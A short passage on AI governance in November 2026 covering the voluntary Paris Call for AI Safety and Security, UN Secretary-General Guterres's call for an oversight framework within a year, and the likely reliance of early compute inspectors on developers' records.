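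On 9 November, six countries and ten companies endorsed the voluntary Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which promises outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) notes that neither the United States nor China signed it, and that it has no deadlines or common risk limits. A company that misdescribed its training would therefore not exceed any limit in the text.

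On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop a global framework with independent oversight within a year (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). Harack and colleagues' plan for monitoring data centres would take several years of work, so if governments agreed on a compute limit by Guterres's deadline, the first inspectors would probably have to rely mostly on developers' records, interviews and the models themselves.
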